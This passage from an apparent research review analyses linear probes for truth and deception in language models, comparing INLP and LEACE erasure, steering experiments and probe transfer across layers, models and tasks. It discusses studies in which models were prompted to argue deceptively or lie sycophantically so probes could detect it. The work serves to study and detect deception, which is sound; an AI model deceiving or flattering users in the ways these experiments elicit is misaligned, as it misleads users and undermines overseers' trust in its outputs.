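One round of INLP is rarely enough because a classifier's direction seldom covers the whole difference between the classes. In the earlier example with truth along (1, 0) and a nuisance along (0.6, 0.8), logistic regression finds the direction (0.81, −0.59). Projecting it out leaves the direction (0.59, 0.81). The true and false averages still differ along this direction, so a second probe has an AUROC of 0.66. INLP therefore finds two "truth directions" in data with one truth coordinate.

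The number of INLP rounds is therefore a poor count of truth features. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had Qwen models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions and trained probes to detect the deceptive arguments. Using INLP, they found about 20 directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in models with 7 and 14 billion, and concluded that many linear directions encode deception. But a single well-chosen projection would have removed all the linearly readable information.

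### LEACE and the difference of means

That projection follows from a theorem in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), which states that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same average activation. If the true and false averages are equal, any linear score has the same average in both classes. Because the usual training losses are convex, varying the score around that average cannot lower the expected loss. If the averages differ, a probe with small weights along the difference achieves a lower loss than the constant guess.

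Removing the difference of means, δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, is therefore necessary and sufficient to erase a true/false label. This difference is a single direction, no matter how many rounds INLP would take.

The simplest way is to project every activation onto the space perpendicular to δ, but this also discards any nuisance variation along δ. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change, in mean squared distance, that equalises the averages. It rescales the activations so that every direction has variance 1 and none are correlated, removes the component along the rescaled δ, and then undoes the rescaling. For a binary label the three operations reduce to

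r(x) = x − δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ,

where μ is the average activation and Σ the covariance of all the items. The vector w is Fisher's discriminant. LEACE thus uses the direction of the best probe to measure how much truth signal an item carries, and the difference of means to take that amount out.

In the same example, a true statement at (1, 0) with a nuisance of (1.2, 1.6) added is at (2.2, 1.6). LEACE moves it to (1.16, 1.6), which is almost exactly the nuisance part. The perpendicular projection moves it to (0, 1.6), which also removes the nuisance's first coordinate.

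Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE on BERT by erasing the part of speech of each word, a label with 18 values. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet the tags could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one, whereas LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the difference of means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

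Some of INLP's extra damage comes from its classifiers. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) found that a probe put weight on other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the concept's own features. Projecting out that probe's direction also removes part of those other features.

LEACE makes the average representations of true and false statements equal, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still beat chance on AUROC. For example, if every false statement scores 0, while true ones score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise, both classes average 0 but the AUROC is 0.9. When Ying and colleagues erased a kind of truth with LEACE, probes retrained on that kind fell to an AUROC of about 0.5, so this limitation does not affect their results.

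### From general to specific with Stratified INLP

Ying and colleagues knew that INLP is an inefficient eraser, but they used it because they wanted to study the mutually perpendicular directions it produces, each of which classifies well. Their procedure, Stratified INLP, first trains a probe on all domains together (the five kinds of truth, the two kinds of lie and the earlier deception tests) and applies INLP for several rounds. It then repeats this on subsets of the domains, and finally on each domain alone, always projecting out all the directions found so far.

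The main text lists 5 directions extracted from all domains, then 3 from the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements, 6 from the definitional, empirical and fictional ones, and 4 from each single domain. An appendix gives a different sequence, with 5 from all domains, 3 from the deception tests, 4 from the same four kinds of statement and 10 from the same three. These add up to 22 shared directions, but another label in the same appendix gives 21. The counts are therefore weak evidence of the size of each layer of the hierarchy.

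The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. The next four also worked across domains. The directions extracted last were accurate on their own domain and mostly near chance on the others. Ying and colleagues take this as constructive evidence that highly general and highly specific truth directions coexist.

The five general directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the number depends on the erasure method. Let δ₁, δ₂ and so on be the differences of means in each domain. If the domains are equally large and each is half true, the pooled difference of means is the average of these vectors. Projecting it out leaves remainders that sum to zero. The dot products of any direction w with these remainders then also sum to zero, so w cannot rank true items above false ones in every domain unless the scores have unusual distributions.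 Stratified INLP with difference-of-means probes would therefore find at most one general direction in any model. Finding more with fitted probes shows that each round left part of the pooled difference behind.

The order of removal also affects which directions are classified as general. In the earlier example of two domains with no feature in common and means (2, 0) and (0, 2), a procedure that starts with joint training finds the summed direction (1, 1) and classifies it as general. A procedure that starts with the single domains removes (1, 0) and then (0, 1), which leaves no direction to classify as general. If the domains did share a direction, removing it for one would make truth unreadable in the other.

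The specific directions raise a different problem, because a nuisance feature of one dataset, such as a habit of wording in the claims that Gemini wrote, could produce the same scores. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the generated text may contain spurious features. They define a truth direction only by what it encodes, so a dataset-specific cue would qualify.

### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

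A second experiment by Ying and colleagues comes closer to reversing the order. They used LEACE to erase one of the five kinds of truth, then retrained probes on every domain and tested each probe on all domains. Probes trained on the other four kinds still scored almost perfectly on their own data. Every probe scored at chance on the erased kind, as the theorem guarantees. The informative scores are for transfer between two kinds of truth after the researchers erased a third.

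Before the erasure, probes transferred well among all five kinds of truth. Afterward, some of these transfers still worked and others failed completely, and which ones failed depended on both the erased domain and the training domain.

Four invented models with identity covariance illustrate why this is informative. In each, a researcher erases the empirical truth direction, trains a probe on definitional statements, and tests it on fictional and logical ones.

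| Invented model | Transfer before erasure | Definitional, after | Fictional, after | Logical, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction serves every kind of truth | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Each kind has its own direction | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One shared direction (strength 3), plus one for each kind (strength 4) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| One direction for definitional, empirical and fictional truth, another for definitional and logical truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

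If all kinds of truth share a single direction, erasing one should erase them all, whereas if their directions are separate, probes should not transfer at all. In the observed pattern, a probe stays perfect on its own dataset and transfers to some domains but not others, which looks most like the last row. The simple forms of the two explanations for failed transfer don't account for this pattern, because they assume that two datasets either share the general truth direction or share nothing.

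A general direction whose strength varies across domains can partly imitate a direction that only some domains share. Suppose the general direction has strength 3 in the source, 4 in the erased domain, 10 in one target and 2 in another. Suppose also that the source and the erased domain have their own specific directions, of strength 4 and 1. Erasure then lowers transfer from 1.00 to 0.73 on the first target and from 0.96 to 0.55 on the second. Transfer partly survives on one target and nearly disappears on the other, even though this model has no direction that only some domains share. The model does not easily explain transfer that stays high on one target and falls to chance on another.

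Ying and colleagues also estimated how much each possible group of domains shares. They assumed that each group has a subspace of some capacity, and that a probe's transfer from A to B is the sum of its weights on the subspaces whose groups include both. They also assumed that erasing domain E eliminates every subspace whose group includes E. They then looked for the capacities with the smallest total that reproduced the measured scores. The largest capacities went to groups of 3 to 6 domains, which they describe as a mathematical validation of partial overlap.

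The capacity model's assumption about erasure undermines this result. LEACE removes one direction for a binary label, but the model treats it as if it removed everything the erased domain shares with others. In the third row of the table, transfer from definitional to fictional statements remains at 0.96 after empirical truth is erased, because the general direction partly survives. The capacity model would have to attribute that score to a subspace shared by definitional and fictional truth but not empirical truth, and no such subspace exists. The same error, repeated for each erased domain, would spread the capacity over groups of intermediate size even though the only shared direction is fully general. The failures at chance are better evidence for partial sharing than the fitted capacities.

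Shared nuisance features could also produce groups. One candidate is the word "not", which marks many false claims in the four domains whose data Gemini wrote. In the ethical data, a user describes an act and the reply is "This is wrong." or "This is not wrong.", so the reply with "not" is true for some acts and false for others. A direction for "not" would then separate true from false claims in those four domains but not in the ethical data, as would a truth direction with limited scope.

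Evidence from other models suggests that the overlaps are not peculiar to one network. Vicidomini estimated a separate truth axis for each category of fact in 14 small models and compared the angles between these axes across models. Agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models, with a mean of 0.798 after a correction for how reliably he could measure each model. The shared pattern was absent at the embedding layer, before the models had processed the sentence. But he used the same sentences for every model, so consistent quirks in the wording of a category could explain some of the agreement.

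### Steering on factual questions

Erasure and probing show what information a classifier can extract from a model, which may not be the information the model uses. In BERT, Belrose and colleagues found that erasing part-of-speech information harmed word prediction most at layer 11, although probes detected this information best at earlier layers. Ying and colleagues therefore tested whether steering along their truth directions changes Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

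Their test set was 1,024 questions from a verified version of SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, taken from a different question. For each question they computed

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer),

then added a multiple of one direction to the output of layer 15 and measured how much diff changed. The multiple was −2 for every direction, so the directions presumably point from true to false. They compared one general direction with 14 domain-specific ones, which Stratified INLP had extracted from their own datasets and from earlier collections of factual statements.

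Steering along the 14 specific directions raised diff by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both changes are small. If the model gave the correct answer twice the probability of the wrong one, a specific direction would typically raise the ratio from 2 to about 2.10, and the general direction would lower it to about 1.86. The effects were largest on questions where the model was already most confident in the right answer, at about +0.10 and −0.11 respectively. They were minimal where it preferred the wrong answer, so steering changed the model's confidence but rarely, if ever, corrected an error.

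The effective specific directions lowered the probability of the wrong answer and barely changed that of the correct answer. The general direction raised both probabilities, but it raised the wrong answer's more.

A shift of 0.05 needs a baseline, because any change to the activations affects a model's output somewhat. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards saying they did not know an answer. The difference-of-means direction raised abstentions on uncertain errors by 18 to 44 percentage points, but random directions with the same side effect on unrelated text also raised them, by 1 to 9 points. Ying and colleagues used the same multiple for every direction, which does not equalise these side effects.

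### Readings of the general direction's failure

Ying and colleagues' suggestion that the general direction is a superposition of domain-specific ones does not explain the result by itself. The effects of small pushes along different directions approximately add up, so if each direction in a sum makes the correct answer more likely, the sum should too. Some component of the general direction must therefore lower the preference for correct answers.

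The experiment also did not steer with the components of such a sum. Stratified INLP projects out the general directions before extracting the specific ones, so the two sets are perpendicular, and the general direction cannot be a sum of the specific directions tested. It could still be a sum of the directions that single-domain probes find before any projection, and steering with those would test the superposition interpretation more directly.

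Sycophancy may be the harmful component of the general direction. Ying and colleagues point out that this direction mixes factual and sycophancy-related variation, and the sycophancy-specific direction lowered the preference for correct answers even more than the general one did. But sycophancy was only one of many domains, and the average effect of the specific directions was positive even with sycophancy included, so sycophancy would need more than an equal share of the weight to make the general direction's effect negative. That is possible, since logistic regression with a weak penalty depends most on items near the boundary, and a domain that is hard to classify supplies more of them. Training a general direction without the sycophancy data would show whether the negative effect disappears.

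Steering with probe directions may also be partly responsible for the reversal. EleutherAI, a research group, proves in a blog post that adding the difference of means, δ, is the safest choice when nobody knows which direction the model uses. Suppose the model represents truth along an unknown direction β that predicts the labels better than a constant does. Then β·δ is always positive, so adding δ always moves activations towards truth along β. Other directions have no such guarantee. In the tilt example, β = (1, 2) predicts truth weakly, with an AUROC of 0.62, but its dot product with the nearly perfect logistic regression direction (0.81, −0.59) is −0.37, so steering towards truth along the probe direction would move activations away from truth along β.

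Sadeghi and Becker compared steering on TruthfulQA along a series of directions between the Fisher discriminant and the difference of means. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed predictions on neutral text equally. The best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of means did. Weak steering by the general direction is therefore compatible with a shared truth representation, as Marks and Tegmark's interventions with logistic regression also suggested. But the use of probes cannot fully explain the contrast with the domain-specific directions, because those came from probes too.

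Finally, SimpleQA may favour factual directions, because it asks for facts and several of the specific directions came from datasets of facts, such as Azaria and Mitchell's. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, and it limits their broader conclusion that reliable intervention seems to require domain-specific directions. A fairer comparison would test several behaviours, including whether the model keeps a correct answer when a user disagrees. If the general direction helped with the other behaviours and the factual ones did not, its poor result on SimpleQA would reflect the choice of test.

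## Changing the layer, the model or the task while the probe recipe stays fixed

A researcher can also keep the probe recipe fixed (the type of classifier, the penalty, the token and the training statements) and change the activations the probe reads by varying the layer, the model or the task. If one recipe transfers in one model but fails in another, neither the classifier nor the data alone can explain the difference, so something in the activations must have changed. Bao and colleagues used this reasoning when they attributed failures on negated statements to weaker models.

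But the activations can change without any change in how the model represents truth. In the invented datasets where a nuisance feature reverses between source and target, truth had the same strength in every row of the table, yet the transfer AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.03 as the nuisance grew. Probes trained on two models that encode truth identically could therefore have transfer scores this far apart.

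A recipe can also suit one model's activations better than another's. Suppose model B's activations are model A's divided by √10, so both have the same geometry. In the example where nuisance variation moves from u in the source to v in the target, a probe with penalty k = 1 scores 0.75 on the target in model A. Every variance is ten times smaller in model B, so the same penalty acts as k = 10 would in A, and the probe scores 0.83. A researcher might conclude that B has a more general truth feature, although the models differ only in scale. Repeating the comparison with several penalties would expose the mistake.

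### Layers of one model

Changing the layer is the simplest version of this design because the model, statements and labels all stay the same. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on city statements at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were inverted on negations up to layer 10 and transferred well in the middle layers, but their home scores were near-perfect throughout, so home scores alone would not have revealed the difference.

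They then measured the shares of truth-related variance along t_P, the direction whose sign flips under negation, and along the general truth direction t_G. At layer 7 the shares were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G had the larger share while t_P's was falling. If the shares are proportional to the squared lengths of two perpendicular directions, the cosine between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements is about −0.58 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12 and positive by layer 16, which fits the change from inverted to successful transfer.

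Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore see the two-dimensional truth subspace as a stage in the model's processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth.

They also infer that the model has not yet computed truth in the early layers, but the shares don't establish this. At layer 7, t_P is about 1.95 times as long as t_G, close to the ratio of 2 in the invented example with means (1, 2) and (1, −2). In that example, a usable truth direction existed although the source-trained probe missed it, so the model may already have a weak but usable truth feature at layer 7. Training a probe there on affirmative and negated statements together, then testing it on a new topic, would help settle whether it does.

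They used the same weight decay and 1,000 training steps at every layer, but activations in such models tend to grow with depth, so weight decay probably has a weaker effect in later layers. This difference alone is unlikely to turn an AUROC near 0 into one near 1.

No single layer suits every task. Truth became readable in the early to middle layers for simple city facts, but much later for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists. The ratio of between-class to within-class variance, which Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues used to choose a layer, peaked at different depths for different tasks. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-step sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 reached only about 0.65 on sums of the same kind. So a probe trained on cities would do poorly on sums at that layer even if the model used one truth direction for both in later layers.

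### Separating a wrong layer from a real difference

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether probes fail to transfer between kinds of deception because they read the wrong layer, using Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar concluded that the cause was geometric, not a layer mismatch.

A published summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* describes three conditions:

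1. Train a probe on the source at the layer that is best for the source, and test it on the target at that layer.
2. Apply the same weights to target activations from the layer that is best for the target.
3. Retrain the probe on the source data at the target's best layer, and test it there.

Comparing the first two conditions is meant to isolate the layer mismatch, and comparing the last two is meant to show what retraining adds. According to the summary, AUROC fell by a net 0.048 in the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 in the 27-billion-parameter one, so moving to the target's best layer slightly hurt transfer. Gaps of 0.336 and 0.425 remained, presumably relative to target-trained probes.

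The second condition is hard to interpret because it applies weights fitted at one layer to activations from another. Poulis and colleagues found that the direction of probes for the same task varies across early layers and becomes stable only in later ones, so weights moved between layers can fail for that reason alone. Comparing the first and third conditions avoids this problem.

Even that comparison covers only two layers per pair of datasets, each chosen for its home score. The city probes show that a layer with an excellent home score can be useless for transfer. Home scores in Gemma 3 were also too close to perfect to identify a best layer. The best probes on the main dataset scored at least 0.998 in all four models, and their layers ranged from 8 of 26 in the smallest model to 33 of 34 in the next smallest. Training a probe on the source dataset at every layer and plotting its score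 on the target would be a more complete test.

The gap that remains after fixing the layer includes everything the source-trained probe missed, whatever the reason. Yoo and Skapars closed most of a similar gap at a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restricting the probe to selected principal components, while still fitting its weights to source labels. Kumar's result therefore makes the choice of layer a less likely cause, but probe overfitting remains possible.

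Kumar also rejects the hypothesis that deception is a single linear direction, because probes limited to the first principal component reached only 0.61 to 0.80. But those low scores show only that the direction of greatest variation isn't the one that best separates honest from deceptive items. A logistic regression probe that scores 0.998 also uses a single direction.

### Larger models

The best-known result from changing the model comes from Marks and Tegmark, whose probes generalised better in larger models. They also plotted "larger than" and "smaller than" statements along the directions of greatest variation. In LLaMA-2-13B, the two kinds of statement separated into true and false along opposite directions, but in LLaMA-2-70B they did so along a common one. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent surface properties of a text and that larger ones develop more abstract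 features, possibly including truth.

In the 13-billion-parameter model's plot, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two number datasets. The dominant feature's relation to truth therefore reverses between them, as it would if the feature were the size of the first number. A truth feature that varies less could still lie outside the plotted plane. There is some reason to think one does, because probes trained on both kinds of comparison in that model transferred well to the Spanish vocabulary statements.

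The comparison between model sizes isn't perfectly controlled either. Marks and Tegmark chose the layer separately for each model, by swapping activations between prompts and checking which swaps changed whether the model labeled a statement true or false. The number of activations per token also rises from 5,120 to 8,192, while the training split for one number dataset stays at 1,584 statements. In the Gaussian model with identity covariance, this raises the squared error of a difference-of-means probe, about d/n, from 3.2 to 5.2. Probes on the larger model should therefore fit more noise, but they transferred better, so noise cannot explain the improvement.

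Gemma 3 results from a fixed probe recipe could mislead readers into concluding that the larger model has no stable representation of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on plainly worded text and tested them on eight other styles, including pirate speech, slang and sarcasm, according to its summary. Mean AUROC was 0.759 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 in the 27-billion-parameter one.

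Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. Mean AUROC on the unseen styles rose to 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger, so Kumar attributes the apparent effect of scale to the narrow training data. The new probes may be detecting an instruction to lie rather than deception itself, because all the main datasets contrast honest and deceptive system prompts. In one dataset, the model still answered correctly on 29% to 41% of the items labelled deceptive.

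### Base models and chat models

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The two have the same architecture and number of activations, so they are a closer match than two models of different sizes. Ying and colleagues compared base and chat models by training probes on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements and testing the probes on sycophantic lying.

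| Model | Base model, AUROC on sycophancy | Chat model, AUROC on sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The smaller 3-billion-parameter Llama followed the same pattern. In every pair for which Ying and colleagues tuned the layer, the best layer was the same in the base and chat versions, so a change of layer doesn't explain the difference. They conclude that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

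With identity covariance, transfer depends on how much of the target's difference of means lies along the source probe. A fall from 0.74 to 0.62 corresponds to losing a little over half of that component. Post-training could have weakened the truth signal in the sycophancy items by that much. Alternatively, the signal could have stayed the same while the source probe picked up an extra, unrelated feature 1.85 times as long as its original direction. This could be a feature for doing what the user asked, which would accompany truth in the factual statements but would not separate honest from sycophantic replies, since both agree with the user.

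The labels may also differ between the base and chat models, because an item counts as a lie when a model abandons its earlier answer. If each model supplied its own answers, the probes were applied to different items. If both models processed the chat model's answers, the labels mark where the chat model abandoned its earlier answer, not where the base model did.

In the two Qwen models, the difference between base and chat versions appeared only under the stronger penalty, which shows how much the result can depend on the probe recipe. Because a stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, post-training may have shifted Qwen's class averages more than the boundary that best separates the classes. Or the lighter penalty may fit enough noise to hide a real change. In either case, the evidence that post-training reorganises the representation of truth is stronger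 for Llama than for Qwen.

Even the base models' 0.74 is far below what a probe trained on sycophancy can reach, so post-training can explain only part of the transfer failure.

### Counting and arithmetic

Changing the task can affect both whether the model computes a statement's truth and how it represents the result. Poulis and colleagues tried to vary difficulty while keeping the required knowledge constant. They judged difficulty by the number of steps needed to check a statement. Their factual tasks all use the locations of cities, but the harder ones combine more facts.

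The two-city task looks like counting but can be solved by checking each city in turn, and a target-trained probe reached an AUROC of about 1.0 on it. This shortcut no longer works with three cities, and the AUROC of a target-trained probe dropped to roughly 0.8. Adding a fourth and a fifth city made little further difference, which suggests that most of the drop came from having to count at all.

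On the five-city task, the two-city probe scored an AUROC of 0.57, while a probe trained on the task itself scored 0.82. Of the two-city probe's 0.43 shortfall from a perfect score, about 0.18 is truth information that even the target-trained probe could not find. The other 0.25 is information that was readable but that the two-city probe missed. This split is rough because AUROC isn't an additive scale. Only the second part is a failure of transfer that needs to be explained by a missing shared truth representation or probe overfitting.

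The result doesn't favour either explanation. The two-city probe might have learned a feature for "both cities match" that has no counterpart in longer lists, or the model might use the same truth feature in both tasks, but differences in wording or length hid it. The sentences get longer as the tasks get harder, and Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length. Training a probe on counting tasks with several list lengths and testing it on a new length would reduce this problem.

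Arithmetic is closer to a case of missing information. The false equations are off by between 1 and 10, so the model must calculate precisely to detect them. In later layers, probes could tell true one-step sums from false ones, but a probe trained on two-step equations scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Even a probe trained on three-step equations scored only 0.59 under a prompt asking for a judgement, which suggests that there is little truth information to find.

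The low probe score on three-step equations could mean that the model failed to calculate the answer, or that it represents the answer in a form a linear probe cannot read. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would help separate these explanations. If the model usually judged the equations correctly, the low score would point to a non-linear or distributed encoding, whereas if it guessed, there would be no truth value to represent.

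They also present two-dimensional plots in which true and false items overlap more as the tasks become harder, but these plots show only a small part of the activations. At layer 25, the probe's direction accounted for 17% of the variance for simple city facts but only 1.0% for one-step sums, yet the probe still separated true sums from false ones well. Because a truth signal can be small but reliable, overlap in a plot is weaker evidence than the AUROC of a probe trained on the target data.

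### Asking the model to judge a statement

Most of these experiments give the model only the statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that puts "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. The statements and labels were the same, but for simple city facts, negations and conjunctions, the directions of probes trained with and without the instruction were almost perpendicular. Probes trained with differently worded instructions to judge the statement, however, were highly aligned with one another.

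Low cosine similarities can be misleading, as they were for the pairs of datasets that Ying and colleagues compared. Poulis and colleagues therefore also measured transfer by applying probes trained on bare statements to the activations under the instruction. Scores fell moderately for arithmetic and sharply at particular layers for affirmative and negated city facts. For the counting tasks, there was a large gap throughout.

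Several controls narrow down the cause:

- Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made almost no difference, so the identity of the last token was not responsible.
- Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" gave probes close to those for bare statements.
- Replacing the question with "Green table running bright." or "Read the following sentence." also shifted the direction, though less, and transfer between tasks stayed similar to that for bare statements.

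The full effect therefore needs both the request for a judgement and the cue to give it.

The instruction also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on bare one-step sums averaged 0.96 on the three simple factual tasks, while one trained on two-step equations did poorly. With an instruction, the one-step probe averaged 1.0 and the two-step probe 0.96. This is some of the better evidence for a shared direction, because equations and city names share almost no wording, and a probe is unlikely to learn geography from sums. In the two Gemma models, however, the instruction mainly improved transfer from the counting tasks to the simple factual ones, so its effect depends on the model family.

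The shared direction may encode the answer the model is about to give, not the truth of the statement. After "Answer:", the model has to prepare its next word, so a probe could detect an upcoming "yes". That would explain why the effect needs the final cue and why different wordings give similar directions. Asking "Is the following incorrect?" would distinguish these possibilities, because the correct answer for a true statement would then be "no". The probe's ranking of true and false statements should reverse if it detects the upcoming answer and stay the same if it detects truth.

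### Altering the wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning. They added typos or stray punctuation, reordered clauses to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They also negated the statements, which reverses their truth value. They both trained and tested the probe on altered statements, whereas a transfer experiment would train it on the original wording. The scores therefore resemble those of a target-trained probe and indicate whether truth is still readable after the change, not whether a probe trained on the original wording would still work.

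To put the alterations on one scale, they used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token given the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They then fitted a line to each probe's AUROC against the average perplexity of the altered data. A more negative slope means that the probe's ability to separate true from false statements declines faster as the text becomes less predictable to the model.

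On Azaria and Mitchell's statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 before any alteration, and their scores fell as perplexity rose. The same happened with a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two answers. Haller and colleagues conclude that truth representations rest on superficial resemblance to the training text and that the limited generalisation of probes stems from the models. The slopes for the neural network probe vary widely, however:

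| Model | Azaria and Mitchell's statements | MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.29 ± 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 ± 0.07 | 0.08 ± 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −1.76 ± 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −5.30 ± 1.54 |

The smaller Gemma model shows no clear decline on either dataset, which fits poorly with the conclusion that all the models degrade. The steep slope for the largest Llama is also hard to attribute to its representations, because larger Llama models were slightly more robust with P(True), which needs no trained classifier. The neural network probe had the same hidden layers, five passes through the data and no weight decay for every model, although the 70-billion-parameter model has twice as many activations per token as the 8-billion-parameter one. This recipe may suit the larger model less well.

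Haller and colleagues also chose each layer using the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If a model needs more layers to process a misspelt or reordered sentence, a probe may be able to read truth only at a later layer than in the original. Some typos could also remove the information needed to judge a statement, for example by garbling the name that decides whether it is true. Choosing a new layer for each alteration would test the first possibility, and asking people to judge the altered statements would test the second.

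Translation lowered the AUROC without noticeably raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. Limiting the MMLU data to questions the model had answered correctly raised the scores but left the slopes nearly the same, at −0.67 compared with −0.53 for all questions. The truth signal therefore still weakened under odd wording, even when the model knew the answer under normal wording.

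Negation affected neither perplexity nor the AUROC of the trained probes. Haller and colleagues infer that the probe, not the model's representations, caused the failure Levinstein and Herrmann observed on negated statements. The AUROC result rules out missing information, since a probe trained on negated statements could separate true ones from false ones. It doesn't show that affirmative and negated statements share a truth direction, because a separate direction for each would give the same scores.
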